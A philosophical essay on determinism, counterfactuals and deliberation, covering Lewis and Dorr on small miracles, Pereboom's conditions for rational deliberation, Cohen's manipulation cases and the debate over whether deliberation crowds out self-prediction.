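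Šuster, in *Arguing about Free Will*, notes that it is hard to say whether Lewis rejects a premise of the argument or its form. Lewis thinks we can render a law false in the weak sense of ability, so in that sense he rejects a premise. In the strong sense, he can accept that no one can render the past or the laws false, but then the transfer rule fails. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, gives the example of Polly, who keeps her arm down but is able to raise it, and who has no control over Quentin, who is asleep. Nothing she can do would be or cause an event inconsistent with "Quentin is asleep", or with "Polly raises her arm if and only if Quentin is awake". These two truths together entail that she does not raise her arm, yet she could easily make that conclusion false.

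Incompatibilists reply that even the weak ability is hard to believe in, because it is natural to think that we can do only what is possible given the past and the laws, whether or not our acts would *cause* any violation. Lewis shows that compatibilists need not believe in absurd powers, but he does not show that J could have raised his hand. To show that, he needed an account of ability. In an outline found after his death in 2001, which Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle discuss in *Nihil Obstat*, he proposes that a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it, where an obstacle is something that robustly prevents it.

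### If she had blinked

Incompatibilists also have to choose between the past and the laws. Even if J could not have raised his hand, we can ask what would have been the case if he had. Dorr states the problem without mentioning abilities. Suppose that a woman did not blink at a certain moment, and consider four claims:

- Past: some complete description of an early stretch of history would still have been true if she had blinked.
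- Laws: the laws of nature would all still have been true if she had blinked.
- Closure: whatever follows from things that would have been true if she had blinked would also have been true.
- Triviality: if determinism is true, everything that is actually true would still have been true if she had blinked.

Past, Laws and Closure together imply Triviality. But she didn't in fact blink, so Triviality implies the absurd conclusion that, in a deterministic world, if she had blinked, she would not have blinked. Closure is very hard to give up, which leaves Past and Laws as the candidates for rejection.

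Dorr thinks this also weakens the Consequence Argument, whose premises resemble Past and Laws but concern everything a person can do. Those premises appeal to us for much the same reasons, so anyone who has given up Past in the case of the blink needs a special reason to accept the similar premise about what people can do.

A man looking down from a tenth-floor window at a concrete pavement may say "if I had jumped, I would have been killed". He may also say "if I had jumped, it would have been because someone had put up a safety net". The second is a backtracking counterfactual, on which the past would have been different if the present act had been different. In some conversations we do imagine a very different past in this way, but people normally use conditionals like the first, and these are the ones Lewis and Dorr disagree about.

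On Lewis's view, if the woman had blinked, history would have been exactly the same until at most a few seconds before the blink. The divergence would have been a "small miracle", a local exception to the actual laws, probably somewhere in her head. This explains why we rely on our knowledge of the past when we say things like "if John had forgotten breakfast today, it would have been the first time in months".

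Lewis rejected the alternative because small differences between deterministic worlds tend to grow. He feared that if we kept the laws, we might have to imagine a past quite unlike ours. Dorr replies that our best deterministic theories are continuous. Let F(x, s) be the state that s develops into after a time x, and let d measure how different two states are. Then for any initial state s, any length of time t and any ε > 0, however small, every initial state s′ that is close enough to s satisfies

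d(F(x, s′), F(x, s)) < ε for all x from 0 to t.

So some worlds obey our laws and stay as close to our history as we like for as long as we like. And since small differences grow quickly, worlds that are practically indistinguishable until a given moment can differ widely a few seconds later. In some of them, the woman's neurons will fire differently, so she will blink. This step relies on a plausible but unproved conjecture from statistical mechanics. Dorr concludes that if she had blinked, the past would have been different all the way back, but only microscopically until shortly before the blink.

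### What each view costs

Dorr's main objection to small miracles concerns Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a simple and true deterministic law. In a public debate, Nancy wrongly claims that the law has isolated exceptions. If the past would have been the same whatever happened at the debate, then had someone merely handed Frank a glass of water, the law would have been false and he would have been wrong all along. Lewis's defenders can reply that the law would still have been *almost* true, but it would have had the kind of isolated exception that Nancy claimed.

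The same reasoning affects regret. Whenever Frank does something foolish, he can tell himself that if he hadn't, his life's work would have been wrong. If he cares about that more than anything else at stake, he should be glad he was foolish. It also affects his choices, if he judges acts by what would happen if he did them. Suppose he always buys ten lottery tickets when he leaves the house, and so expects to buy them today. He will then think that his career would have been a mistake if he didn't buy them, which gives him a reason to buy them. (Bets on the laws themselves make the problem more acute.)

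Holding the laws fixed also creates problems. "If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday, the United States would have been left without a president" seems true if everyone in the line of succession was in the city. But no comet was near, so under our laws one could have hit yesterday only if its path had been different for weeks or years. Astronomers would probably have seen it coming, and the president would have left. Dorr could accept that the sentence is false, or keep the history of the *Earth* roughly fixed and suppose that a series of flukes stopped the astronomers from noticing.

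Frank has a counterpart, Lavinia, who has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with a certain law, entail that no glass of water stands on her lectern during a particular debate. On Dorr's view, if we had put a glass there, her career would have been devoted to a mistake. He finds this much easier to accept, since she chose to devote her career to a claim about that very lectern. A law can be simple enough for someone to believe and defend, but nobody could state the relevant facts about the early universe directly, because they involve vast numbers of particles and extremely precise measurements. This difference seems to me the best reason to prefer Dorr's view.

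The claim that the past would have been different if someone had acted otherwise also doesn't seem to imply that present acts cause past events. Lewis too has to allow for some difference in the recent past. Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, imagine people in New York saying "if we were at Wimbledon right now, we'd be watching Djokovic play tennis". The speakers assume that they would have set out earlier and travelled in the normal way, not that they would have arrived a second ago, bewildered or dead. Yet being at Wimbledon now would not have caused the journey. If a difference of several hours doesn't require backward causation, it is hard to see why a microscopic difference over billions of years should.

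Holguín and Teitel themselves think the dispute has no general answer, because what we hold fixed varies too much between conversations. We can say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea he would have used catapults, or that he would have used atomic bombs, depending on what interests us. *Special-science counterfactuals* (2022) offers a way around the problem for many everyday conditionals. A world that is deterministic in its fundamental physics may still be indeterministic at a higher level of description, so the same large-scale past may leave more than one future open.

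### Unable to go, but safe if she had gone

Finally, suppose determinism is true and the Consequence Argument succeeds. The Londoner stays at the table, and a small bomb kills her. It follows that she could not have gone to the shelter, or at least that she could not have gone given the actual past and laws of nature, which is how *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* (2025) puts the more cautious conclusion.

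On both Lewis's view and Dorr's, she would have lived if she had gone to the shelter, so it does not follow that she would have died. Lewis holds that a tiny exception to the laws of nature in her brain would have sent her there, while Dorr holds that an imperceptibly different past would have led her there. On both views, the same small bomb would have fallen on the house.

As with logical fatalism, her death counts as strongly inevitable only because no other act is open to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, incompatibilists and compatibilists widely agree that determinism does not make our choices powerless.

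## What a deliberator must believe about the options

Suppose the Londoner is still at her table, wondering whether to go to the shelter. She believes in determinism and accepts the Consequence Argument, so she thinks only one of her two options is really open, though she doesn't know which. Several philosophers have argued that she can't deliberate without contradicting herself.

### The charge of inconsistency

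Richard Taylor, Carl Ginet and van Inwagen held the belief-in-ability thesis, that anyone who deliberates about whether to do A or B believes that she can do A and believes that she can do B. Her behaviour shows this belief, even if she never says it to herself. If the thesis is right, the Londoner believes that she can go and that she can stay, but that she cannot do both. Van Inwagen concluded that anyone who rejects free will condemns herself to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency".

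Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, points out that this problem arises only for people who think that nobody ever has more than one option, whatever their reason for thinking so. Chevarie-Cossette calls them leeway sceptics. A determinist who is also a compatibilist can avoid the problem, because she can still believe that both of her options are open. Cohen, in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, excludes such determinists by assuming that compatibilism is false and counting a deliberator as rational only if she has no false belief about it. But a rational person can be mistaken. In Chevarie-Cossette's example, the ancient doctor Galen could deliberate rationally about whether to bleed a patient, although he was wrong to think that bleeding might help.

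Even for leeway sceptics, it is harder than it seems to show that a determinist who deliberates contradicts herself. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, observes that a determinist believes that whatever she will do is already determined, but doesn't believe this of going in particular, or of staying. She contradicts herself only if deliberation also requires her to believe, of each option, that nothing yet determines whether she will take it. Since she will take one of them, she would then have to believe that something she will do is undetermined.

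One might argue that a deliberator must believe her action is undetermined, because nobody can deliberate about what she already believes she will do. Kapitan replies that this shows only that a deliberator *lacks* a certain belief. Someone can lack the belief that her action is determined without believing that it is undetermined.

### Open as far as one can tell

Kapitan imagines a hiker who has stopped at a fork and is deciding which path to take. A companion asks whether he knows of anything that will cause him to choose one or the other. He says no, and adds that as far as he can tell it is entirely up to him. Kapitan takes "as far as I can tell" seriously. On his account, a person regards an act as open if and only if

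- she presumes that she would do it if and only if she chose to; and
- she presumes that nothing she believes implies that she will do it, or that she won't.

Both parts are needed. Nadia is in an ice cream shop and knows that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. But she dislikes the taste and it gives her a rash, and she believes that this will cause her not to choose it, so she doesn't regard chocolate as an open option. A man in a locked room may know that at eleven o'clock the door will either be flung open or stay locked. His beliefs don't imply which will happen, but he can't deliberate about whether to open the door at eleven, because his choice will make no difference.

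A determinist can satisfy both parts, because she doesn't know enough about the past and the laws of nature to work out what she will do. Daniel Dennett defended a similar view in 1984 using an imaginary deterministic robot, which has a real opportunity whenever the result of its deliberation will determine what happens. In Dana Nelkin's version, deliberators must believe their deliberation will explain why they do one thing instead of another, such as ordering a starter instead of a salad.

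Derk Pereboom's conditions (2014) have become the usual target of critics. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, quotes and defends them. They amount to the following:

- **Epistemic openness.** To deliberate rationally among distinct acts A₁, …, Aₙ, a person must not be certain, of any of them, that she will do it or that she won't. In addition, either (a) her doing it is consistent with everything that is settled for her in the context, or (b) if it isn't, she does not believe that it isn't.
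- **Deliberative efficacy.** To deliberate rationally about whether to do A₁ or A₂, she must believe that if her deliberation led her to judge A₁ best, then under normal conditions she would do A₁ on the basis of that deliberation. She must believe the same about A₂.

A proposition is "settled" for someone if she believes it and ignores any doubts she has about it while she deliberates. Clause (b) allows for people who have not put two and two together. The Londoner may take it for granted that the warden locks the shelter at nine, that it is three minutes to nine, and that the walk takes five minutes. Until she notices what follows, she can still deliberate rationally about sheltering there. (Whether she may assign probabilities to her own choices is a separate question.)

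The phrase "under normal conditions" allows for weakness of will. In Cohen's example, a millionaire is deciding how much to give to charity and suspects she will give less than she thinks she should. Her deliberation still seems rational.

### Two doors

Van Inwagen asks us to imagine a person in a room with two doors. She believes one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but she has no idea which is which. She seems unable to deliberate about which door to leave by. The belief-in-ability thesis explains this, because she doesn't believe of each door that she can leave by it. But a leeway sceptic seems to be in the same position whenever she deliberates, since she thinks all her options but one are closed and doesn't know which one is open.

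The woman satisfies the openness condition, because leaving by either door is consistent with everything she believes. So if openness were the only requirement, she could deliberate about which door to leave by.

However, she fails the efficacy condition, which requires her to believe both of these:

- If I judged it best to leave by the left door, I would leave by the left door.
- If I judged it best to leave by the right door, I would leave by the right door.

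She knows that one of the doors is locked, so at least one of these must be false. But in the Londoner's case, "if I judged it best to go, I would go" and "if I judged it best to stay, I would stay" can both be true in a deterministic world, even though she will make only one of these judgements. So she can believe both conditionals even while she thinks that only one of the acts is open to her.

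The efficacy condition also explains one of Taylor's cases. A soldier knows that he has to obey the daily order about bearing arms and that his officers have already posted today's, but he hasn't seen it. He can't deliberate about whether to arm himself, because whether he does will depend on the order and not on what he thinks best.

Nelkin adds that the woman in the room can still deliberate about which handle to try, since she would try whichever one she judged it best to try. If the carpet is more worn in front of one door, she has evidence to weigh, but otherwise she may as well toss a coin. Kapitan wonders whether deliberating about trying to do something differs from deliberating about doing it. If it doesn't, he would weaken his own efficacy requirement, so that she need only think her choice would probably succeed.

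### Deliberation that cannot find the way out

The hotel guest from the earlier sections is in a similar position. Suppose first that he knows one staircase is clear and the other blocked, but not which is which. He can walk down either staircase, so he can deliberate about which to take. But he can't deliberate about which to *escape* by, because he knows that one would not get him out, however good an idea taking it seemed. There is a way to escape, but he can't find it by deliberating, since nothing he could take into account favours the clear staircase.

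Now suppose, as in the original story, that he has no idea that either staircase is blocked. He believes that if he judged it best to escape by the left staircase, he would escape by it. This is false, but Pereboom's condition requires only that he believe it. He can therefore deliberate rationally about how to escape, go left because he came up that way, and die. His deliberation can be rational even though his death is weakly inevitable, because its rationality depends on what he believes, while weak inevitability depends on what would in fact happen if he tried to escape and on what he could find out.

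The woman in the room is also not bound to stay there, because if the left door doesn't open, she can try the right one. If trying the locked door set off an alarm that sealed both, she would get only one attempt. Even then, her staying would be weakly inevitable only if something, such as a habit of going for the nearer door, settled that she would try the locked one.

### A predictor who unlocks the door

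Levy (2006), in *Determinist deliberations*, argues that compatibilists need to show not only consistency but also that a person can deliberate while believing in determinism without great psychological strain. He offers a new version of the two-door example, which Pećnjak and Anić (2026) quote and criticize in *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*. Sally knows that an alien scientist, who predicts human decisions perfectly, has predicted which of two doors she will choose, and that only that door is unlocked. Levy thinks that Sally can deliberate, because which door she goes through depends on the result of her deliberation.

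Van Inwagen thought that all philosophers of deliberation accepted at least a minimal version of the belief-in-ability thesis, on which nobody can deliberate about an act without believing it possible for her to perform it. Sally, like the woman in van Inwagen's room, believes that only one door is passable but doesn't know which. If she can deliberate about which to go through, the thesis looks false. Levy rejects even the minimal version in *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*.

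Whether Sally satisfies the efficacy condition depends on how we read its conditionals. Suppose the predictor foresaw that she would choose the left door and unlocked only that door. Before she chooses, she can accept both "if I choose left, I will get through" and "if I choose right, I will get through" as indicative conditionals, because she is sure that the prediction is correct. But if we read them as counterfactuals and hold the prediction fixed, the second is false, because the right door would be locked if she chose it. Both counterfactuals are true only if we read them as backtracking, so that the predictor would have made a different prediction if she had chosen differently.

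Kapitan wrote that his efficacy requirement raises no special problem whether we read it as indicative or counterfactual. The choice of reading matters in Sally's case, but much less in that of the Londoner, who would reach the shelter if she chose to go, whether or not anyone had predicted it. The Londoner's defence against the charge of inconsistency therefore doesn't depend on whether Sally can deliberate.

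### Is there any deliberation in a deterministic world?

Pećnjak and Anić deny that Sally deliberates. They say she may as well grab a handle without thinking, since the door she grabs is bound to be the unlocked one. This is right if all she wants is to get out. But if one door led to a garden and the other to a cellar, she would have reason to think about which she preferred.

Their main argument is about what happens in a deterministic world, not about what people in it believe:

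1. If determinism is true, the initial state of the world and the laws of nature determine every later state, including every mental state.
2. Deliberation is an extended process in which an agent weighs incompatible alternatives and eventually chooses one by her own extra effort.
3. It is something she actively does, not something that happens to her.
4. In a deterministic world, no one initiates or controls her own mental processes.
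5. So if determinism is true, there is no deliberation.

On this view, thoughts merely occur in Sally, and her impression that she is deliberating is an illusion. Pećnjak and Anić also conclude that people who believe in determinism but live in a world where it is false really do deliberate, and are only mistaken about their world.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Pećnjak and Anić support it by saying that initial states and laws fully explain Sally's thoughts, so any control of her own would be redundant. But earlier states and laws also fully explained the recovery of the patient in the first section, and the drug that cured her was not redundant. Similarly, the Londoner can get to the shelter because she weighed the risks, even if earlier events determined that she would weigh them. Pećnjak and Anić could insist that control requires being able to start a causal chain that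 nothing earlier determines, but that would make the fourth step true by definition, and a compatibilist will reject the definition.

They could still be right about the word "deliberation". People in a deterministic world would then do something else that feels the same and has the same effects, and a person facing an air raid would have just as much reason to do it.

### Thoughts that someone else has arranged

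Widerker, in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, makes a related objection that does concern beliefs. In his example, scientists arrange Jones's brain while he is asleep so that soon after waking he will go through a process that seems to him like composing a poem. They tell him this, and he believes them. Widerker thinks Jones would not regard himself as really composing a poem, because it seems to someone composing that she determines how the work goes, and Jones would have to regard this impression as an illusion. Widerker thinks that, likewise, if Jones knew the scientists had arranged for him to deliberate in a certain way, he would not regard himself as deliberating in the ordinary sense. Widerker concludes that Pereboom has not explained how a determinist's position is any better.

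Whether Jones is right to think that he isn't composing depends on what the scientists did. If they wrote the poem themselves and his brain is only playing it back, he is right, because a line will stay in the poem however much he dislikes it. But suppose they only made sure that he would start writing, and that his own ear for rhythm would settle each line. He would then cross out any line he disliked, and he could reasonably think the poem was his. A determinist will say that ordinary deliberation is like this second case. Widerker can answer that deliberation seems to be more than this, because it seems to us that nothing earlier settles how it will go. Philosophers disagree about whether it does seem that way.

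In Cohen's more detailed example, Betty has two buttons. The left one pays her $1,000, which would help with her debts, and the right one sends the money to Oxfam. She believes that a team of neuroscientists has tossed a coin to decide which button she will press. They will make sure she presses that button by briefly making her more or less selfish while she deliberates. They will not change her judgement about which button she has most reason to press, but she will press the one they have picked whatever she judges. She doesn't know which one they have picked.

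Cohen argues that Betty satisfies all the conditions that compatibilists have proposed, including Pereboom's, but can't deliberate rationally about which button to press. He supports this with a principle about causal influence. Suppose you believe that someone else will do one of two things, one of which will ensure that an event happens and the other that it doesn't, and that you can't affect which they do. Then you can't rationally deliberate about whether to let the event happen. For example, Alex is watching a billiards match on television. If the player strikes the cue ball to the left, one ball will go in, and if to the right, another will. Alex can't deliberate about which ball to allow into the pocket. Cohen thinks that Betty is in the same position, because she can't affect the coin toss.

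He then changes what Betty believes, one step at a time:

1. The scientists will influence her while she deliberates.
2. They programmed her at the beginning of her life to press a certain button.
3. The way her community brought her up determines which button she will press.
4. Determinism is true, and she is an ordinary person with an ordinary upbringing.

Cohen finds no relevant difference between neighbouring cases. If Betty can't rationally deliberate in the first case, then she can't in the fourth, and neither can anyone else who believes in determinism. Cohen models this argument on Pereboom's argument that people in a deterministic world are not morally responsible for what they do, and thinks that either both arguments succeed or both fail.

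Caruso decided what to wear one morning while believing that earlier causes determined his choice, and he is more certain that he did so rationally than he is of any philosophical argument against it. So he thinks that Betty can deliberate in the fourth case, and therefore in all of them. He says she differs from Alex because the causes of her pressing a button pass through her own thinking and decision, while nothing that happens in Alex's head affects the match. Cohen had considered making an exception for a person's own decisions and rejected it as ad hoc, though he did not expect compatibilists to agree. Caruso's explanation seems a good enough reason for the exception, since deliberation is a way of making decisions rather than observing them.

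Caruso nevertheless accepts Pereboom's argument that people in such cases are not responsible. He thinks deserving blame requires more control than deliberating does, so the argument about responsibility can succeed while the one about deliberation fails.

But Cohen may have conceded too much in granting that Betty satisfies the efficacy condition in the first case. He says she does because the condition is about normal conditions, and she knows that hers are not normal. Under her actual conditions, however, she resembles the woman with the two doors, because she knows that there is one button she would not press even if she judged it best. An ordinary determinist knows no such thing about her options. This is a relevant difference between the first case and the fourth, and it does not depend on whether scientists or natural causes are responsible.

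Cohen could reply that a condition about actual circumstances would also exclude the weak-willed millionaire. He also discusses a weaker condition, suggested by Pereboom, that a deliberator need only believe she *might* act on her judgement. Betty believes this too, but only because the coin might have landed in favour of the button she judges best. Unlike the millionaire, who thinks that her judgement may fail to move her, Betty is sure that hers will make no difference to which button she presses.

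### Assumptions in place of beliefs

Most people who deliberate are not sure that their options are available. In *Sceptical Deliberations*, James is deciding whether to walk to work by Oxford Street or Divinity Street. He has no belief about whether either is blocked and assumes that both are open. Chevarie-Cossette concludes that the belief-in-ability thesis and Pereboom's efficacy condition both demand too much, since James deliberates rationally without the beliefs they require. The Londoner can likewise deliberate rationally with no idea whether there is still room in the shelter.

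There are limits to what a person can reasonably assume. James can't plan to buy a yacht on the assumption that he will win the lottery. In particular, he shouldn't assume something he reasonably believes to be false. Chevarie-Cossette therefore replaces the two requirements with negative ones. A rational deliberator must not believe that at least one of her options is closed, even if she doesn't know which. She also must not believe that there is an option she would, under normal circumstances, fail to carry out if she decided on it.

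Someone with no opinion about free will satisfies both requirements, while a leeway sceptic satisfies only the one about carrying out decisions. Since either requirement explains what is wrong in the two-door case, we can't use that case to determine whether leeway sceptics can deliberate.

Chevarie-Cossette argues that deliberation aims at a decision, and that it would be odd to decide "I shall swim this afternoon, though I can't". Decisions help us to plan, and nobody can plan on doing what she believes she can't do. His example is Skye, a leeway sceptic, who believes that nobody can do anything other than what they actually do. She is choosing between a run and a swim. If she decides to run and expects to do so, she can infer that running was the open option. But if she decides to visit her mother in two weeks and suspects that she won't, she also has to suspect that she *can't*. Other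 people can doubt that they will keep a resolution and still be sure that they could.

He admits it is hard to say how many options must be open. Someone with a hundred options can deliberate if she believes one is closed, but not if she believes only one is open, and he thinks having two options and believing one is closed is more like the second case. Kapitan would disagree. He imagines an astrologer telling Nadia it is already determined that she will not choose one of the 32 remaining flavours, without saying which. She is hungry, she knows she will get whatever she chooses, and she will choose best if she thinks about it. Kapitan adds that all this would still be true even if she believed it was determined exactly which flavour she would choose.

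The leeway sceptic can say, with Kapitan, that a decision needs only to be effective. In a later chapter, Chevarie-Cossette, in *Deliberation and the Possibility of Skepticism*, replies with a dilemma. G. E. Moore and others proposed that "I can do it" means roughly "I would do it if I chose to". Critics found counterexamples, and Chevarie-Cossette thinks that similar ones refute the efficacy condition:

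- A forgetful man can deliberate about whether to call his mother tomorrow, even though he can't presume that he would call, or even try to, if he decided to. So the condition is too strong.
- A man with a phobia of red sweets would eat one if he decided to, but he is unable to decide to. He can't rationally deliberate about eating one, so the condition is too weak.

He argues that if philosophers can repair the condition, they can repair Moore's analysis in the same way, in which case people can often do otherwise and leeway scepticism is false. If philosophers can't repair the condition, leeway sceptics have no explanation of how they can deliberate.

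A leeway sceptic can reply, at least in part, that Pereboom's version begins with what a person *judges best*, not with what she decides. A man who judged it best to eat the red sweet would still not eat it, so Pereboom's version gives the right result. (It helps less when two options seem equally good and the person just has to pick one.) This version also doesn't commit the sceptic to Moore's analysis. She can believe that she would go to the shelter if she judged it best, and still deny that this is enough to make her able to go, since she may be unable to make that judgement.

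Emergencies are also an awkward case for a strict requirement. Chevarie-Cossette discusses Karen Nielsen's example, based on the climber Aron Ralston, whose hand was trapped under a boulder in a Utah canyon. Someone in his position may doubt that he could bring himself to cut off his hand, but if he will otherwise die, he would be irrational not to consider doing so. Chevarie-Cossette suggests that high stakes may change what a person can reasonably believe or assume, or that it can be useful to deliberate in a way that is otherwise irrational. On either view, a person facing death should not stop looking for a way out merely because she suspects there isn't one.

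### Believing that an option is open, and its being open

The two-door case does not establish the belief-in-ability thesis, since the efficacy condition explains it equally well. Kapitan, Pereboom and Chevarie-Cossette still agree that a person can't, at least ordinarily, deliberate rationally about doing something she is sure she can't do. They disagree about someone who thinks that one of her options is closed but doesn't know which.

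Even if deliberators must believe that they have more than one option, the belief might be false. Hector-Neri Castañeda, whom Kapitan quotes, accepted this possibility and said that the universe would then be "ugly", because we would have to presuppose a falsehood to think about what to do. Accounts like Kapitan's don't settle whether the belief is false. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* points out that such accounts can explain why we mistakenly seem free if we are not, or serve as compatibilist accounts of our freedom if we are.

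Even in ordinary cases, a deliberator's beliefs about her options can differ from the facts. If the warden has locked the shelter and the Londoner doesn't know it, she can still deliberate rationally about sheltering there, though she would not get in. If the shelter is open but she is convinced that it is locked, she will not consider going there, and may die five minutes away from it.

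## Predicting one's own choices

Someone who knows the Londoner well might think it 70% likely that she will go to the shelter. It is less clear whether she can think so herself while she is still deciding. Pereboom's openness condition requires only that she not be certain what she will do. But Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a deliberator should not assign any probabilities to her own options, a view Levi summarized by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction.

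Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two versions of the claim:

- Weak thesis: a person who is choosing among options gives none of them a probability of 0 or 1.
- Strong thesis: she gives none of them any probability.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) endorses both theses, with small corrections. The Londoner can be certain that she will either go or stay. In Levi's version of the weak thesis, each option must remain a "serious possibility" for her, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out. Both theses concern only the choice she is making now, and Levi allows her to assign probabilities to other people's choices and to her own later ones.

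### Betting on one's own act

The main argument for the strong thesis relies on a standard way of measuring credences. Suppose a bet pays 100 if it rains tomorrow. If someone would be equally willing to buy or sell this bet for 45, her credence in rain is 45/100. Only the ratio of price to prize matters, so a bet on rain that costs 9 and pays 20 should seem equally fair to her.

Spohn pointed out in 1977 that bets on one's own acts don't work like this. Imagine a diner who prefers white wine to red by 4 units of utility and is offered a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she orders red. She should take the bet and order red, because the net gain of 5 outweighs her preference. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the net gain is only 2, so she should refuse it and order white. The ratio of price to prize is ⅔ in both cases. Her choice depends on the net gain, not the ratio, so her betting doesn't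 reveal any credence that she will order red.

Levi treats the wine and the bet as a single choice. Suppose a bet on white costs C and pays S. The diner can combine either wine with taking or refusing the bet. If C is less than S, her best combination is to take the bet and order white, and if C equals S, she loses nothing by doing so. She would therefore pay up to S for the bet, and if credences are betting rates, her credence that she will order white is 1. By the weak thesis, red is then no longer an option for her. The same reasoning applies whenever she prefers one option to another, so a rational person's only options would be the best ones, and the principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. To avoid this result, Levi denies that she should have credences in her options. He thinks such credences would be useless if she couldn't use them to work out expected utilities,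 though not contradictory.

Rabinowicz objects that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do just one of them. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he should not accelerate. Similarly, the diner can safely pay the whole prize for a bet on white only if she is sure that she will order white. Levi answers that she cannot have this doubt, because taking the bet and ordering white is one of her options, and she must believe that she would carry out any option she chose. He seems right about the combined choice. If so, her willingness to make it shows which wine she wants, not how confident she was beforehand that she would order it.

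### Credences that bets cannot measure

Rabinowicz grants that bets can't measure a credence in one's present act, since the offer of a bet may change how likely the act is. He concludes that credences are not always betting rates. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example that doesn't involve choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he imagines he would still be awake at 5 a.m. The bet would change the credence it was supposed to measure, but that doesn't mean he had no credence before.

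Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in principle reveal a person's credence in her own act. The diner agrees to a price C and a prize S for a bet on red, and somebody else then decides whether she must buy the bet or sell it. If she has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives her no reason to order either wine. Let p be her credence that she will order red. Then:

value of buying = pS − C  
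value of selling = C − pS

One of these is negative unless C/S = p. So if she refuses any agreement that could leave her with a negative expected utility on either side, she will accept only at a price that matches her credence. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so completely ignorant of which side they will get, so this is not a practical way to measure credences.

Spohn had a simpler argument too, that credences in one's own acts have no use. The diner orders the wine she likes best, however likely or unlikely she was to order it. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Liu and Price (2019) quote at length in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he thinks we can avoid it by keeping the probability of an act out of the calculation of its expected utility. The Londoner's calculation already does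 this, since it contains her credences about the bombs but none about whether she will go. Rabinowicz adds that a harmless credence does not need removing, and that it may even save time. If she is very unlikely to choose an option that looks unattractive, she need not think about it for long. (In some problems, a person's credences about her own act also make her choice unstable.)

Hájek argues that the strong thesis would forbid many other credences. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. His credence that she will worry would have to equal his credence that he will go to Iraq, so the thesis would forbid both. And if he thought in the afternoon that he was 50% likely to order red wine at dinner, he would have to lose this credence when he began to deliberate, even if he had learned nothing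 new. He also thinks a diner can judge, while reading the menu, that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol.

Liu and Price reply in *Heart of DARCness* (2019) that credences often lapse in this way. Their detective, Marple, was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say she is 75% confident now, and she doesn't yet have a new figure. Liu and Price also think much of the dispute is about words. A phone assistant could predict its owner's choices from his past behaviour, and whether its figures count as *his* credences depends on how we define a credence.

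They agree more on what Joyce calls evidential autonomy, the claim that a deliberator may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do. If the Londoner has ignored the last nine sirens, her neighbour has good evidence that she will ignore the tenth, but her record gives her no reason to ignore it. This seems to be the part of Levi's slogan that is right. The strong thesis goes further, and the petrol example makes it hard to believe.

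### Decisions as beliefs that make themselves true

If people don't decide by looking at evidence about what they will do, we need some other explanation of how they usually know what they are about to do. J. David Velleman's is that a decision is itself a belief. Alison Fernandes sets out his view in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* with the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading:

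1. Tamsin has some desire to go to bed and some desire to read.
2. Like every agent, she also has a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what she is doing. This gives her a motive to do whatever she expects to do.
3. If she comes to believe that she will go to bed, the extra motive may tip the balance, and she will go. If she comes to believe that she will read, she will read.
4. She knows this, so she knows that either belief would be true if she formed it.

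Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*, the freedom to affirm any of several incompatible statements without risk of being wrong. A doctor has a similar freedom when he says, in front of a nurse, which ward the nurse will take a patient to, since he will be right whichever ward he names. Velleman holds that Tamsin has this freedom even if her total evidence proves that she will go to bed. He thinks we feel free because we mistake this licence to believe different things for a real possibility of doing different things.

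In Velleman's account, the belief causes the act that makes it true. Joyce and Jenann Ismael hold instead that the belief is about the decision and is itself the decision, rather than its cause. When Tamsin comes to believe that she is deciding to go to bed, she thereby decides to, much as someone who says "I promise" thereby promises. On Joyce's model, her confidence that she will decide to go to bed rises and falls as she weighs the reasons, and she normally stops deliberating once she is certain. He therefore says that deliberation requires prediction. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) concludes that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions.

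Fernandes has two objections to both accounts. The first is that they give people epistemic freedom over the wrong beliefs. Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her that she will go to bed, and she believes it because she trusts him. Her wish to do what she expects is then enough to make her go. Her belief makes itself true, and she may know that believing she would take a bath would have done the same. She therefore has epistemic freedom over the belief, although she formed it on evidence, as she might form a belief about anyone else. So epistemic freedom can't explain why we seem free when we decide but not when we simply believe what we're told.

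Her other objection is about justification. Tamsin finds out what her son Carlo believes he will get for Christmas and, within reason, buys it, and Carlo knows this. If he came to believe that he would get a toy bear, he would be right and would then have good evidence for his belief. But he has no more reason to expect a bear than a train, so he isn't justified in forming either belief. Similarly, Tamsin may be justified in believing that she will go to bed once she believes it, but this doesn't justify her in forming the belief.

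Fernandes suspects that these accounts seem plausible only because we assume that Tamsin can form either belief at will, which not everyone can do. Raamy is so stubborn that he would swim into a river full of crocodiles if he believed he would, but he is too terrified by the thought to form that belief. He knows this, and does not feel free to swim. If we explain the difference between them by saying that Tamsin seems able to believe whichever she likes, we assume the freedom we wanted to explain.

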